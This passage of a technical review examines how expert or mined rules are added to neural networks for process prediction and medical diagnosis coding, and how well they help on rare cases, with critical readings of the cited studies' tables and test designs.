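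The selection of test cases favours the rules. Of the 100 machines with corroded pumps, 60 need an unplanned repair. If a test includes only those 60, a network that always follows the rule gets every one right. The 40 machines for which the rule is wrong can enter the test only through the random sample. The compliant part of the test therefore cannot show the harm from following the rule when the label disagrees with it, and averaging over the whole test set hides most of the harm that appears in the random part.

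On Sepsis, accuracy rose by ten points. A 31-point rise on the compliant cases alone would account for this, and if the rise there was larger, accuracy on the other cases could even have fallen. The test shows that rules can teach a network a pattern with few training examples, but it does not measure the loss on common cases, which determines whether such a gain is worthwhile.

### Three ways to add a rule

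A companion study, De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, used four logs, six rules per log and a similar test enriched with compliant cases. It had no pruning stage. Instead, the researchers handled each rule in one of three ways, depending on its relation to the outcome:

- *Feature expansion* turns a rule's condition into an extra input. For example, the network receives a feature marking patients who are both elderly and diabetic.
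- *Output refinement* applies a rule directly to the predicted outcome, such as a lower probability of complications after early antibiotics.
- *Parallel constraints* add general rules about the process to the training objective. Only cases that conform to these rules contribute to this part of the loss.

The table gives F1 in percent on the enriched test, again for the LSTM. The semantic loss, which penalises the model for giving probability to forbidden outputs, is another way of training with rules and was included for comparison.

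| Log | Plain network | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network, labels only | Logic Tensor Network with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 71.6 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 91.2 |
| BPIC 2012 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| BPIC 2017 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Traffic Fines | 77.3 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 79.9 |

The semantic loss barely changed the LSTM's results on three logs and slightly lowered its F1 on Sepsis. It helped the transformer more on BPIC 2012, raising F1 from 56.2% to 61.0%, about the same as the Logic Tensor Network with rules (61.4%). De Santis and colleagues regard the semantic loss as only a mild influence on training. On BPIC 2017, more than half of the LSTM's gain came from the new objective with labels only.

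The researchers tested the three ways of adding rules, both separately and in combination, and output refinement helped most. Feature expansion had little effect, and parallel constraints added slightly to the benefit of output refinement. Adding rule features to an ordinary transformer lowered its F1 on Sepsis from 73.7% to 67.0%. The training data contain so few compliant cases that a network has little evidence of what such a feature means.

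The Sepsis result also suggests that pruning is not always necessary. Rules without pruning gave an F1 of 91.2% here, compared with 37.5% for the unfiltered rules on the similar test in the two-stage study. The studies differ in several ways, including how they added the rules and when they stopped training, so the cause is unclear. But the wording and placement of rules may matter at least as much as filtering them afterwards.

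De Santis and colleagues left out an obvious baseline, an ordinary network with the rules enforced on its predictions. They argued that this would act as an oracle, supplying the answers from outside. It would be right wherever a rule applied, because the test cases were chosen so that the rules give the correct outcome. Including it would have shown how much of the gain required training with the rules and how much came from testing on cases where following them is always correct.

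### Correct predictions that break a rule

In *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes*, Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma object that the companion study's method can override predictions that are correct but non-compliant. They say this in a single clause and do not test it. Job 3 in the workshop example shows how this could happen, since two rules outweighed a correct label and changed the forecast.

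Their own rule loss applies only where the true next activity is plausible under the rules, so a mistaken rule cannot penalise the network for predicting the right activity. Parallel constraints have a similar safeguard, because non-conforming cases do not contribute to their loss. Output refinement, the most effective of the three ways of adding rules, has no such exclusion.

Under drift, a rule for a new procedure conflicts with most of the old labels, so the safeguard switches the rule off in the cases where the network needs correcting. De Santis and colleagues designed their method partly for new rules that conflict with past data, and in those cases they intend it to override the old labels.

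Whether an override is an error also depends on what the rule describes. A compliance rule describes what staff should do, but a forecast should predict what they will do. If staff skip a required check in 5% of cases, a network that always predicts compliance will be right in the other 95% and miss every violation. A manager who wants to prevent violations needs warnings about those cases, and training with the rule could remove the warnings.

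## Experiments with rules mined from past cases and results split by rarity

Rules mined from past cases describe what staff do rather than what they should do. Researchers can test these rules on ordinary held-out cases, which avoids two weaknesses of the earlier experiments, which derived rules from the test traces or tested only on cases that obey the rules.

### Masking activities that cannot come next

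In *Masking Neural Networks Using Reachability Graphs to Predict Process Events* (2021), Theis and Darabi used a mined Petri net to exclude activities that cannot come next. They built on the method from their *Decay Replay Mining to Predict Next Process Events* (2019), in which software derives several nets from the training traces and the researchers keep the one that fits best. The software replays each prefix on this net and gives a neural network the position of the tokens, along with how often and how recently tokens entered each place.

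In the masking version, the software also gives the network a list of the activities that the net permits next, as an extra input. It then masks every activity not on the list and rescales the rest.

Suppose the network gives Service 0.7, Unexpected 0.1 and Return 0.2 after an inspection. The workshop's net does not permit Return at that point, so masking changes the probabilities to 0.875, 0.125 and 0. Service is still seven times as likely as Unexpected. A mask therefore corrects the top prediction only if that prediction is forbidden, and it cannot move a rare activity ahead of a common one when both are permitted. Masking also distorts the probabilities of whole sequences over several steps, but Theis and Darabi predicted only the next activity.

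The experiments applied the method to nine datasets from two helpdesk logs, BPIC 2012 and BPIC 2013, with five training runs on each. Performance was measured by AUROC, which for a given activity is the probability that the network gives the activity a higher score in a random case where it comes next than in a random case where it does not. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUROC was 0.0 to 0.5% when common activities counted more, and 0.5 to 1.5% when all activities counted equally.

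The larger gain under equal weighting suggests that rare activities benefited more, but this result is fragile. The tested version also replaced the network's activation function, and without that replacement the equally weighted score did not detectably improve. Small changes to the dropout rate, the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, lowered the equally weighted score and raised the other score.

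Theis and Darabi also simulated a more precise net by cutting the list of permitted activities in half or down to two. They used the true next activity to make sure it stayed on the list, so the cuts removed only wrong answers. As one would expect, scores rose.

### Rare paths missing from the mined net

Theis and Darabi point out that a correct prediction is impossible if the net omits the true next activity. Rare paths are the most likely to be missing, because many discovery programs treat infrequent behaviour as noise. Suppose only 20 of the workshop's 1,000 jobs take the detour, and the program filters it out. The mask then gives Unexpected a probability of zero, even for a machine with a corroded pump.

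After the first error, every later prediction for the job would also be wrong, because in Theis and Darabi's replay a transition fires only if the tokens it needs are present. The token would stay in the place after Inspect while the job went through Unexpected, Repairing and Test, and at each of these steps the mask would permit only Service.

Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Process Discovery*, argue that some infrequent paths follow strict rules and should not count as noise. In their example of an emergency ward, patients with the rare "white" triage priority leave straight after registration. One nurse, Alice, has patients X-rayed before the doctor's visit, while other nurses do it afterwards. The researchers simulated a log of this process and added a misplaced event to 5% of the cases. Two standard process discovery programs, the Inductive Miner and the Heuristic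 Miner, missed the early departures and the different order of steps for Alice's patients.

Their own program keeps an infrequent path if the recorded data predict it. To decide whether activity a leads to activity b, it counts how often a comes directly before b and how often b comes directly before a. It subtracts the second count from the first, then divides the result by the sum of the counts plus one. Suppose Alice's 50 patients have an X-ray directly before their visit, while other nurses' 100 patients have it directly after. The score for "X-ray leads to visit" is (50 − 100) / 151, or −0.33, over all patients. Among Alice's patients alone it is 50 / 51, or 0.98, so the program adds the path to the model.

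Without such a step, mining rules about the data afterwards does not help. Mannhardt and colleagues note that these techniques find rules only for paths already in the process model.

### A classifier at every branch

In *Decision Mining in ProM*, Rozinat and van der Aalst mine the conditions behind the choices in a process. They treat every place in a Petri net with several outgoing arrows as a decision point. Past cases that went through this place become training examples for a classifier that predicts the chosen branch from the case's data. In their example, an insurer makes a full check of a claim if the amount is above 500 and the policy type is normal, and checks only the policy for all other claims.

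The order of activities cannot determine such a choice. In a similar example from Abb and colleagues, three cases in a log have the same activities up to the choice, but the cases worth 2 and 499 euros continue with activity C and the case worth 501 euros continues with D.

Analysts have mostly used decision mining to explain completed cases. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) updates the rules while the process runs. In *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes*, published in September 2026, Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma use mined decisions to guide the prediction of whole suffixes. The preparation has four steps:

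1. The Inductive Miner derives a Petri net from the log.
2. The software marks every place with more than one outgoing transition as a decision point.
3. It aligns each training trace with the closest run of the net. Whenever the run passes a decision point, it records the case's data and the next activity on that branch.
4. It trains one classifier per decision point to predict the activity from the data.

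The data include fixed facts about the case, the latest values recorded with an event, and averages of earlier values. The classifier is CatBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. Hundreds of trees are too many to read a rule from, so a single decision tree trained on the same task provides the explanations.

The classifiers learn only from the 65% of cases in the training set. The net may be derived from more than those cases, because the paper describes it only as coming from the event log. The paper does not mention splitting the cases by date, so some training cases may be later than some test cases. Even so, this setup is much closer to real forecasting than deriving a net from the test traces alone.

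### How guidance changes the ranking

At each decision point, the classifier gives every possible next activity a probability z. The software multiplies the network's probability for that activity by

(ε + (1 − ε) z)^β

and rescales the results to sum to one. The constant ε is 0.001, which keeps any activity from being excluded outright. The exponent β is the guidance strength. It starts at 2 and shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.1) with each predicted step, because later steps rely on predicted data instead of recorded data.

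Suppose the classifier gives the rare continuation 0.9 and the common one 0.08. The two bracketed terms are then 0.9001 and 0.0809. Their ratio is 11.1, and its square is about 124, so guidance can favor the rare continuation even when the network rates the common one up to about 124 times as likely. The table shows how this limit falls during a prediction.

| Steps already predicted | Odds it can overturn, z of 0.9 against 0.08 | Odds it can overturn, z of 1 against 0 |
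|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 5 | 19 to 1 | about 4,400 to 1 |
| 10 | 5.9 to 1 | 161 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.9 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |

At the first step, a confident classifier therefore acts almost like a hard constraint, but a less confident one may have too little influence even when it is right. For example, 60 of the 100 machines with corroded pumps need the unplanned repair. A good classifier gives Unexpected 0.6 and Service 0.4 for these machines, so following it would be right more often than not. A network that reads only the activity names still gives Unexpected 0.2 and Service 0.8. Guidance multiplies the network's probabilities by roughly 0.36 and 0.16 respectively, so Service still scores higher, at 0.128 against 0.072.

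The formula favours the common branch here because it counts that branch's frequency twice. The classifier's 0.6 already reflects how often repairs occur among these machines, and the network's 0.2 adds the overall frequency again. To overturn odds of 4 to 1, the classifier would have to give Unexpected at least 0.67. This threshold rises as the branch gets rarer, and would be 0.88 if only 2% of jobs took the detour.

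### Results with three predictors

Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma tested the guidance on three kinds of network:

- FS-LSTM is a small network that learns only to predict the next step and selects activities greedily.
- GAN-LSTM trains against a second network that tries to tell predicted suffixes from real ones. It uses a beam search with three candidates.
- U-ED-LSTM generates 100 random suffixes for each prefix, and its score is their average similarity to the true one. It is the only one of the three that also receives all the fixed facts about a case.

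The table shows suffix similarity without and with guidance during decoding. Procurement is an artificial log in which exact rules decide three branches.

| Log | FS-LSTM | GAN-LSTM | U-ED-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk | 0.644 → 0.866 | 0.868 → 0.871 | 0.827 → 0.864 |
| BPIC 2020, domestic declarations | 0.889 → 0.931 | 0.925 → 0.931 | 0.774 → 0.840 |
| Procurement | 0.860 → 0.885 | 0.896 → 0.913 | 0.837 → 0.851 |
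| Sepsis | 0.327 → 0.129 | 0.330 → 0.086 | 0.239 → 0.150 |

Guidance helped every predictor on three of the four logs, and it helped most on short prefixes. The researchers chose its settings on separate validation cases, so these gains do not come from tuning the weight on the test set. However, they trained each network only once per configuration and report no significance tests, so gains of a few thousandths may be due to chance.

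The largest gain, 0.222 for FS-LSTM on Helpdesk, is due more to that network's weakness than to the rules. FS-LSTM reached 0.866 with guidance, slightly below the 0.868 that GAN-LSTM reached without it.

The gains of U-ED-LSTM are harder to interpret, because guidance would raise this network's score even if the classifier only repeated the network's own probabilities. Suppose both give Service 0.8 and Unexpected 0.2, and these probabilities are correct. Random samples then match the true activity 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Guidance raises the probability of Service to about 0.98, and the match rate rises to 79% without any new information. Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma take the gains as a sign that guidance adds something even when the network already has all the data. Making the unguided network's choices less random would have shown how much of the gain comes from reduced randomness alone.

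On Procurement, the gains were small even though exact rules decide which branch a case takes. These rules depend on data that do not exist yet when the forecast begins. In one example, a purchase request is rejected twice, and the software then predicts approval because the network has predicted that the budget is approved and the amount is 6,046.76. If the threshold is 6,000, as in the paper's introductory example, a predicted amount 1% lower would have failed the rule.

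### Why the added training loss did almost nothing

Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma also tried using the classifiers during training, through a semantic loss. The loss permits activities that the classifier rates as plausible, with a z of at least 0.2. Most changes in similarity were smaller than 0.01, and the largest was a fall of 0.014 for GAN-LSTM on Sepsis. Combining this loss with guidance during decoding gave about the same results as guidance alone. The researchers conclude that the loss is too weak in its current form.

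Giving the semantic loss a stronger weight might not help much, because it largely repeats what the network already learns from the data. The loss skips every case whose true next activity is implausible under the mined rule. If the true activity is the only plausible one, the semantic loss is identical to the ordinary loss, so it only gives extra weight to cases that follow the rule. Exceptions get no extra weight, so strengthening the loss would do little for them.

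### The failure on Sepsis

On Sepsis, guidance lowered the similarity of FS-LSTM from 0.327 to 0.129 and that of GAN-LSTM by almost three quarters. Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma offer two explanations. The first is that 74% of the test cases belong to variants that never occurred in the training or validation data. The second is that patients often repeat a single activity many times, and the number of repetitions depends on measurements such as white blood cell counts. The network has to predict these measurements, and its errors cause mistakes in the classifier's output, which then distort the next prediction. Without guidance, the network probably predicts an average number of repetitions, which gives a better score.

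The classifier's inputs may add to the problem because they include the latest and average measurements but no explicit count of earlier repetitions. If the predicted measurements barely change, the classifier will keep favoring the same choice, either repeating the activity or stopping at once. Guidance also fades slowly. After ten steps, it can still overturn odds of almost 6 to 1 if the classifier assigns 0.9 to one option and 0.08 to the other. Comparing the lengths of predicted and true suffixes would show whether this happened.

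The experiments used the same guidance settings for all four logs. Testing on validation cases from Sepsis could have exposed the harm before deployment, and setting the guidance strength to zero would have restored the original predictions. Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma advise users to tune the strength on their own validation data and not to apply the method to logs like Sepsis.

The explanations did not reveal the failure. For each prediction that the classifier rates as plausible, the software checks whether the case's data satisfy every condition of the corresponding rule. The data satisfied every condition for 71 to 93% of these predictions on Sepsis, but for only 17 to 37% on BPIC 2020, where guidance improved the predictions. A prediction can therefore be wrong even when the case satisfies its rule completely.

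### Gains on rare and frequent variants

Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma also grouped the test prefixes by how often their variant had occurred in the training and validation data. Rare variants tend to be longer, so the two compared rare and frequent variants of similar length. Without guidance, predictions for variants seen at most five times scored 0.09 to 0.16 lower than those for frequent variants on Helpdesk, and 0.20 to 0.26 lower on BPIC 2020. Rarity therefore makes prediction harder even at similar lengths.

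Guidance improved the predictions for rare variants with two of the three networks:

| Log and network | Gain on all test prefixes | Gain on variants seen at most five times |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk, FS-LSTM | 0.222 | 0.09 |
| Helpdesk, U-ED-LSTM | 0.037 | 0.05 |
| BPIC 2020, FS-LSTM | 0.042 | 0.06 |
| BPIC 2020, U-ED-LSTM | 0.067 | 0.07 |

GAN-LSTM gained almost nothing on rare variants. The other two logs do not allow a comparison because Procurement has no rare variants in its test set and Sepsis has too few frequent ones.

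These results support the claim that mined rules can help rare cases, but not that they help rare cases more than frequent ones. On Helpdesk, FS-LSTM gained more on frequent variants, so guidance widened the gap between frequent and rare ones. U-ED-LSTM gained slightly more on rare variants, but a second training run could reverse that difference. The rules seem to have improved predictions at branches generally, including those in rare variants.

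Overall similarity also rose on both logs, so average results on common cases did not worsen, and the trade-off between rare and common cases described in the theory did not occur. On Sepsis, where guidance made predictions worse, most test cases were rare.

A method without rules shows a clearer trade-off. Madad, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Suffix Prediction for Recommendation via Latent Retrieval over Process Graphs*, trained a network to find the past suffix that best matches a new prefix, and compared it with a frequency-based baseline. The baseline ranked the true suffix first for all standard cases but for none of the complex ones. The network did so for 86% of standard cases and 56% of complex ones. By these figures, the network is right more often overall only if complex cases make up more than a fifth of the total.

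The baseline scored perfectly on one group and zero on the other, which suggests that the groups were split almost entirely by whether the most frequent answer was correct. The true suffix was also always among the candidates, which makes the task easier than a real forecast. Even so, the network was less accurate on rare variants than on frequent ones, as were all three of Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma's predictors on Helpdesk and BPIC 2020.

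### How rules from the same log can add anything

A mined rule cannot contain a fact that is missing from the log, so it would not help with the closed surgery room. It can still improve on a network trained on the same log, most simply by using data the network never received. The classifiers, for example, received fixed facts about each case that FS-LSTM and GAN-LSTM did not.

A separate classifier may also use the same data better. Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma argue that a network trained on whole sequences relies too much on activity names, which are always present, and too little on other data, which are often missing. A classifier given only the cases at one branch has no sequence patterns to use instead.

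Discovery programs also make assumptions that suit business processes. In *Can recurrent neural networks learn process model structure?*, Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt (2022) simulated a process in which parallel activities could occur in 120 different orders. They removed one order from the training data and checked whether an LSTM would still generate that order as often as it should. With settings chosen for next-activity accuracy, the LSTM scored 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. With stronger protection against overfitting, chosen with hindsight, it scored 0.84. The Inductive Miner recovered the process perfectly, even from half of the orders, because its models can represent parallel work directly.

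The same assumptions can also cause errors. In another simulated process, an early choice determined a later one. The Inductive Miner did not capture this dependency, and about half of the traces generated from its model could not occur in the simulated process. The LSTM scored 0.92 on this process with the better settings but only 0.04 with the ordinary ones. A mined net is therefore most likely to help with variants that are rare because parallel activities happened in an unusual order.

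Decision rules can also help with another kind of rare variant, one that combines several fairly common exceptions. Suppose a process has four independent decisions, each with an exceptional branch that 10% of cases take. A case with exceptions at only the first three decisions occurs about once in 1,000 cases, so a network has almost no examples of this sequence to learn from. But those 1,000 cases contain about 100 examples of each exception, and the classifier for each decision learns from all of them, regardless of what happened at the other decisions.

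This does not work if the branch itself is rare. Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma require at least 50 observations in each leaf of a decision tree, where the tree gives its answer. If only 20 jobs ever took the workshop's detour, any leaf that held all of them would also hold at least 30 other jobs. The tree that supplies the explanations gives extra weight to rare branches, but the paper describes no such weighting for the classifier that guides the predictions. A rule for such a rare branch would have to come from someone who already knows why jobs take it.

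## Experiments with medical classifications and expert-written rules

Doctors and biologists have written down much of what they know independently of any particular dataset. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for records and billing, arranges thousands of diagnoses in a tree. For example, the code S72.001A belongs to S72, fractures of the femur, which belongs to S70–S79, injuries to the hip and thigh. The tree can make up for a shortage of examples, and many diagnoses have very few. *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025) describes a typical distribution, in which a few codes for chronic conditions such as diabetes dominate and most codes are rare.

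### Borrowing strength from related diagnoses

A neural network usually represents each diagnosis code by a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts whenever the code appears in training. If only three patients have a diagnosis, its vector stays close to its random starting values. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, replaced this vector with a mixture of the code's own vector and those of its ancestors in a medical classification:

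g_i = Σ_j α_ij e_j.

Here g_i is the final vector for code i, each e_j is the vector of the code itself or of one ancestor, and the weights α_ij are positive and sum to one. The weights come from

α_ij = exp(f(e_i, e_j)) / Σ_k exp(f(e_i, e_k)),

where f is a small neural network that scores how useful ancestor j is for code i. Training adjusts f together with the rest of the predictor.

Suppose a rare kind of pneumonia has the vector (0.2, −0.9), pneumonia has (0.8, 0.5) and respiratory disease has (0.6, 0.1). If f gives them scores of −1, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The mixture is about (0.70, 0.28), close to the vector for pneumonia. Data from every patient with any kind of pneumonia helps to train that vector, so the rare code's representation also draws on patients with other kinds.

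The learned weights varied sensibly with the amount of data. For high blood pressure, a common diagnosis, most of the weight went to the code itself. For a rare jaw disorder with 139 sibling codes, the parent got a large share. For a rare lung condition with only five siblings, most of the weight went to the highest ancestor, because even the parent had few examples.

### GRAM's results by frequency

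Choi and colleagues tested GRAM on two sets of patient records. MIMIC-III covers about 7,500 intensive care patients, who averaged fewer than three visits each. The Sutter data cover about 259,000 patients aged 50 to 90, who averaged 54 visits each. The network used each patient's earlier visits to predict which of 283 groups of diagnoses would appear at the next one.

The table shows the percentage of actual diagnoses that were among the network's top 20 guesses (MIMIC-III) or top 5 (Sutter). Each column covers a fifth of the diagnosis groups, ordered by their frequency in the training data.

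| Data and method | Rarest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Commonest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, plain network | 4.5 | 7.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 | 62.4 |
| MIMIC-III, GRAM | 6.7 | 17.9 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 62.7 |
| MIMIC-III, parent codes only | 5.8 | 13.3 | 24.6 | 26.7 | 63.9 |
| MIMIC-III, random ancestors | 3.3 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 44.9 |
| Sutter, plain network | 0.8 | 26.9 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 49.5 |
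| Sutter, GRAM | 1.5 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| Sutter, parent codes only | 0.9 | 30.8 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 49.2 |
| Sutter, random ancestors | 0.5 | 27.0 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 48.5 |

GRAM helped most in the second-rarest fifth of diagnoses, where accuracy on MIMIC-III rose by more than ten points. The rarest diagnoses remained almost unpredictable. One reason may be that GRAM mixes vectors only for the network's inputs. The network still has to learn to predict each rare group from that group's few examples.

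On the Sutter data, GRAM lost half a point of accuracy on the most common fifth of diagnoses. If that fifth made up 90% of all recorded diagnoses, the rest would have to gain 4.3 points on average to offset the loss. Most of the rest would probably be in the next most common fifth, where GRAM gained only 0.1 points. Overall accuracy may therefore have fallen slightly, although a half-point difference could also be due to chance.

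The row for random ancestors shows the effect of a wrong classification. Choi and colleagues gave each code five ancestors picked at random from the same tree, which lowered accuracy on the most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III from 62.4% to 44.9%. GRAM's learned weights therefore did not compensate for the wrong ancestors on these common cases. On the much larger Sutter data, the same change lowered accuracy by only about one point.

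Replacing every input code with its direct parent reduced the 10,437 codes in the Sutter data to 578. This worked almost as well as GRAM overall, and better for common diagnoses. GRAM was clearly better only for the rarest two fifths of diagnoses.

GRAM's accuracy also depended on its starting vectors, which Choi and colleagues computed from how often codes and their ancestors occurred together. With random starting vectors, accuracy in the second-rarest fifth of MIMIC-III was 10.2% instead of 17.9%. In the rarest fifth of the Sutter data, it was 0.4%, below the plain network's.

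### Do newer models help rare codes more?

*Multi-Ontology Integration with Dual-Axis Propagation for Medical Concept Representation* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares GRAM and several successors on the same task, but with thousands of individual diagnosis codes instead of 283 groups. The paper's method, LINKO, adds three things to GRAM. It uses a language model to create starting vectors from each code's name and broader categories. It passes information up the tree as well as down. It also links diagnoses, drugs and procedures that often occur together, both for individual codes and for broader categories.

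The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a model finds the true diagnoses with few false alarms. A perfect score is 100. LINKO has two versions, and the table uses the one with the better overall score on each dataset.

| Data and method | Rarest band | Second | Third | Commonest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, transformer alone | 28.3 | 58.7 | 46.5 | 67.6 |
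| MIMIC-IV, with GRAM | 29.7 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 68.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, with LINKO | 32.3 | 63.3 | 51.2 | 71.6 |
| MIMIC-III, transformer alone | 28.1 | 54.3 | 49.9 | 73.3 |
| MIMIC-III, with GRAM | 28.8 | 54.8 | 50.6 | 74.4 |
| MIMIC-III, with LINKO | 31.6 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 80.8 |

Compared with the transformer alone, LINKO gained 4.0 points on both the rarest and the most common codes in MIMIC-IV. On MIMIC-III, it gained 3.6 points on the rarest codes and 7.4 on the most common. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues write that LINKO does better than other methods especially for rarer codes, but in this comparison rare codes improved more only in relative terms, because their scores started lower.

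The bands are hard to interpret. The transformer scored 28.5 overall on MIMIC-IV, almost the same as in the rarest band, although its scores in the four bands average 50.3. If the overall score is an average over codes, nearly all codes must be in the rarest band. That band would then include many codes that are not especially rare, and the results would show little about codes with only a handful of patients.

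Most of LINKO's advantage over GRAM seems to come from patient data rather than the classification. Without the links between codes that occur together, LINKO's overall score on MIMIC-IV fell from 32.4 to 30.1, close to GRAM's 30.0.

Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, used the tree more simply. One of their two models adds vectors for the prefixes S, S7 and S72 to the vector for S72.001A. The other connects codes to their broader categories in a graph. They tested each model with seven combinations of levels on two tasks, predicting readmission within 30 days and predicting emergency admission. Using the classification significantly improved 26 of the 28 results. These tasks cover patients in general, so the gains are not specific to rare diagnoses.

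Gains on rare codes can be larger when the input is text. *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding* (2025) studies how to assign codes to written hospital notes. Adding background knowledge such as code descriptions raised F1, computed over all predictions together, by 0.103 for codes with at most ten training examples. Accuracy also improved for more frequent codes. Rare diseases are easier to code from notes than to forecast, because a note may name the disease.

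### Finding similar treatments

A classification can also help without a neural network. Kuhn, Grüger and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Taxonomy Similarity for Next Activity Prediction in Patient Treatment*, predicted the next procedure in a hospital stay by searching for similar earlier stays. If the search requires identical codes, two patients who had slightly different versions of the same operation appear to have nothing in common. Kuhn and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of two codes a and b as

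2 × IC(closest shared ancestor) / (IC(a) + IC(b)).

Information content (IC) is low for broad categories and high for specific ones. Here it is computed from the shape of the tree, so it does not depend on how often a code occurs. If two codes each have an IC of 10 and their closest shared ancestor has an IC of 8.5, their similarity is 0.85.

To compare two stays, the software pairs up their procedures so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It halves a pair's similarity for each position that separates the two procedures. It compares the lists of diagnoses in the same way and combines the two results. It then suggests the next steps from the most similar earlier stays.

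Kuhn and colleagues built 36 event logs from MIMIC-IV, one for each main diagnosis with at least 500 hospital stays. They predicted each stay from all the others in its log. The method made five suggestions, and its score was the similarity between the true next step and the closest suggestion. The comparison method counted codes as similar only if they were identical. The table shows the average scores, in percent, for four of the logs.

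| Main diagnosis | Stays | Variants | Identical codes only | With the classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 3,361 | 2,402 | 43.3 | 57.3 |
| Heart attack | 2,424 | 1,443 | 63.3 | 79.4 |
| Complications of orthopedic implants | 825 | 749 | 42.6 | 61.6 |
| Osteoarthritis of the knee | 1,029 | 90 | 97.0 | 97.3 |

The classification raised the average score across all logs from about 64% to 74%. The improvement was significant in 34 logs, and no log got worse. It was larger in logs with many variants and many different procedures, where identical earlier stays are scarce. The gain was not significant once a stay had ten or more recorded steps, but few stays were that long.

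The scoring favours the method because it uses the same similarity measure as the search. A wrong procedure from the right branch of the tree earns partial credit, and the comparison method does not search for such near misses. Kuhn and colleagues chose this measure because a near miss can still be clinically acceptable and because the experts they consulted preferred the measure. The results do not show how often the exact next procedure was among the five suggestions. The experiment excluded main diagnoses with fewer than 500 stays, so it covers unusual treatments of fairly common conditions, not rare diseases.

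### Rules as a network's starting point

Towell and Shavlik's KBANN, from the early 1990s, was one of the first notable methods for combining written rules with neural networks. It builds a network from the rules before training, turning logical operators into neurons and the statements they connect into links. For example, a neuron can represent "A and B" with a weight of 4 on each input and a threshold of 6. Two true statements give a total of 8, which exceeds the threshold, while one gives only 4, which does not. Training then adjusts the weights to fit the data, and an optional penalty keeps them close to their starting values.

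In principle this suits rare cases well, because the network applies a rule before it is trained on any examples. However, the same structure can also carry over the rule's mistakes.

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on DNA sequences of 60 letters. When a cell processes a copy of a gene, it keeps the segments called exons and cuts out those called introns. The task was to decide whether each sequence contains a boundary from exon to intron, from intron to exon, or neither. Biologists had supplied rules for recognising both kinds of boundary. The full dataset has 3,190 sequences, and the original experiments used 1,000 of them for training.

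Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2023), in *Knowledge injection of Datalog rules via Neural Network Structuring with KINS*, later checked these rules on the full dataset. The rules found only 31 of 767 exon–intron boundaries and 295 of 768 intron–exon boundaries, but they rarely gave false alarms. In their tests on the same data, KBANN reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for a plain network without rules. They suggest that poor rules hurt KBANN because its whole structure mirrors them.

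### Correct rules that did not help the rarest classes

When the rules are poor, it is hard to tell whether the rules or the method caused a failure. Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *A view to a KILL*, avoided this problem by using poker hands, whose classes have exact definitions. A flush, for example, is five cards of the same suit. They trained a network on 25,010 hands and tested it on a million others.

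Their method, KILL, adds a layer after the network's output during training. This layer multiplies the output for each class by 1 + c, where c, from 0 to 1, measures how badly the hand violates that class's rule. If a hand is not a flush but the network gives flush an output of 0.3, the layer can raise this to 0.6, which increases the error that training tries to reduce. The researchers removed the layer after training.

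The table shows average accuracy over 30 training runs.

| Class | Training hands | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,493 | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| Pair | 10,599 | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Two pairs | 1,206 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Three of a kind | 513 | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Straight | 93 | 41.5% | 50.9% |
| Flush | 54 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Full house | 36 | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| Four of a kind | 6 | 18.6% | 19.0% |
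| Straight flush | 5 | 0.3% | 0% |
| Royal flush | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Overall accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.8%. The rules improved predictions for common classes and some fairly rare ones, but had almost no effect on flushes and the three rarest classes. Accuracy on straight flushes fell from 0.3% to 0%, but this is not evidence of harm, because the test set contained only 12 of them and the difference over 30 runs is a single correct answer.

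The network did far better on full houses than on flushes, even though it had fewer examples of full houses, so rarity alone does not explain the results. Magnini and colleagues suspect that the network learned to ignore suits, which matter for only about 0.26% of the training hands.

### Why a training penalty misses near-absent classes

A penalty like KILL's affects the network only through the hands in the training data. For almost all of these hands, the flush rule only discourages false alarms, so a network can satisfy it trivially by never predicting a flush.

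The rules can teach the network to recognise a flush only on hands that are flushes, where they penalise wrong answers such as "nothing". Of the 25,010 training hands, 54 are flushes and five are straight flushes. The network trained on batches of 32 hands, so at most five of the roughly 780 batches in each pass through the data contained a straight flush. Magnini and colleagues point out that a rule has no effect if its class has no training examples. They suspect that this limits all methods that use rules as a training constraint, but they tested only KILL.

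One way around the problem is to generate more examples. A computer could deal thousands of flushes and label them with the rule. This is easy for cards, but a rule about a rare disease does not contain enough information to create realistic patients.

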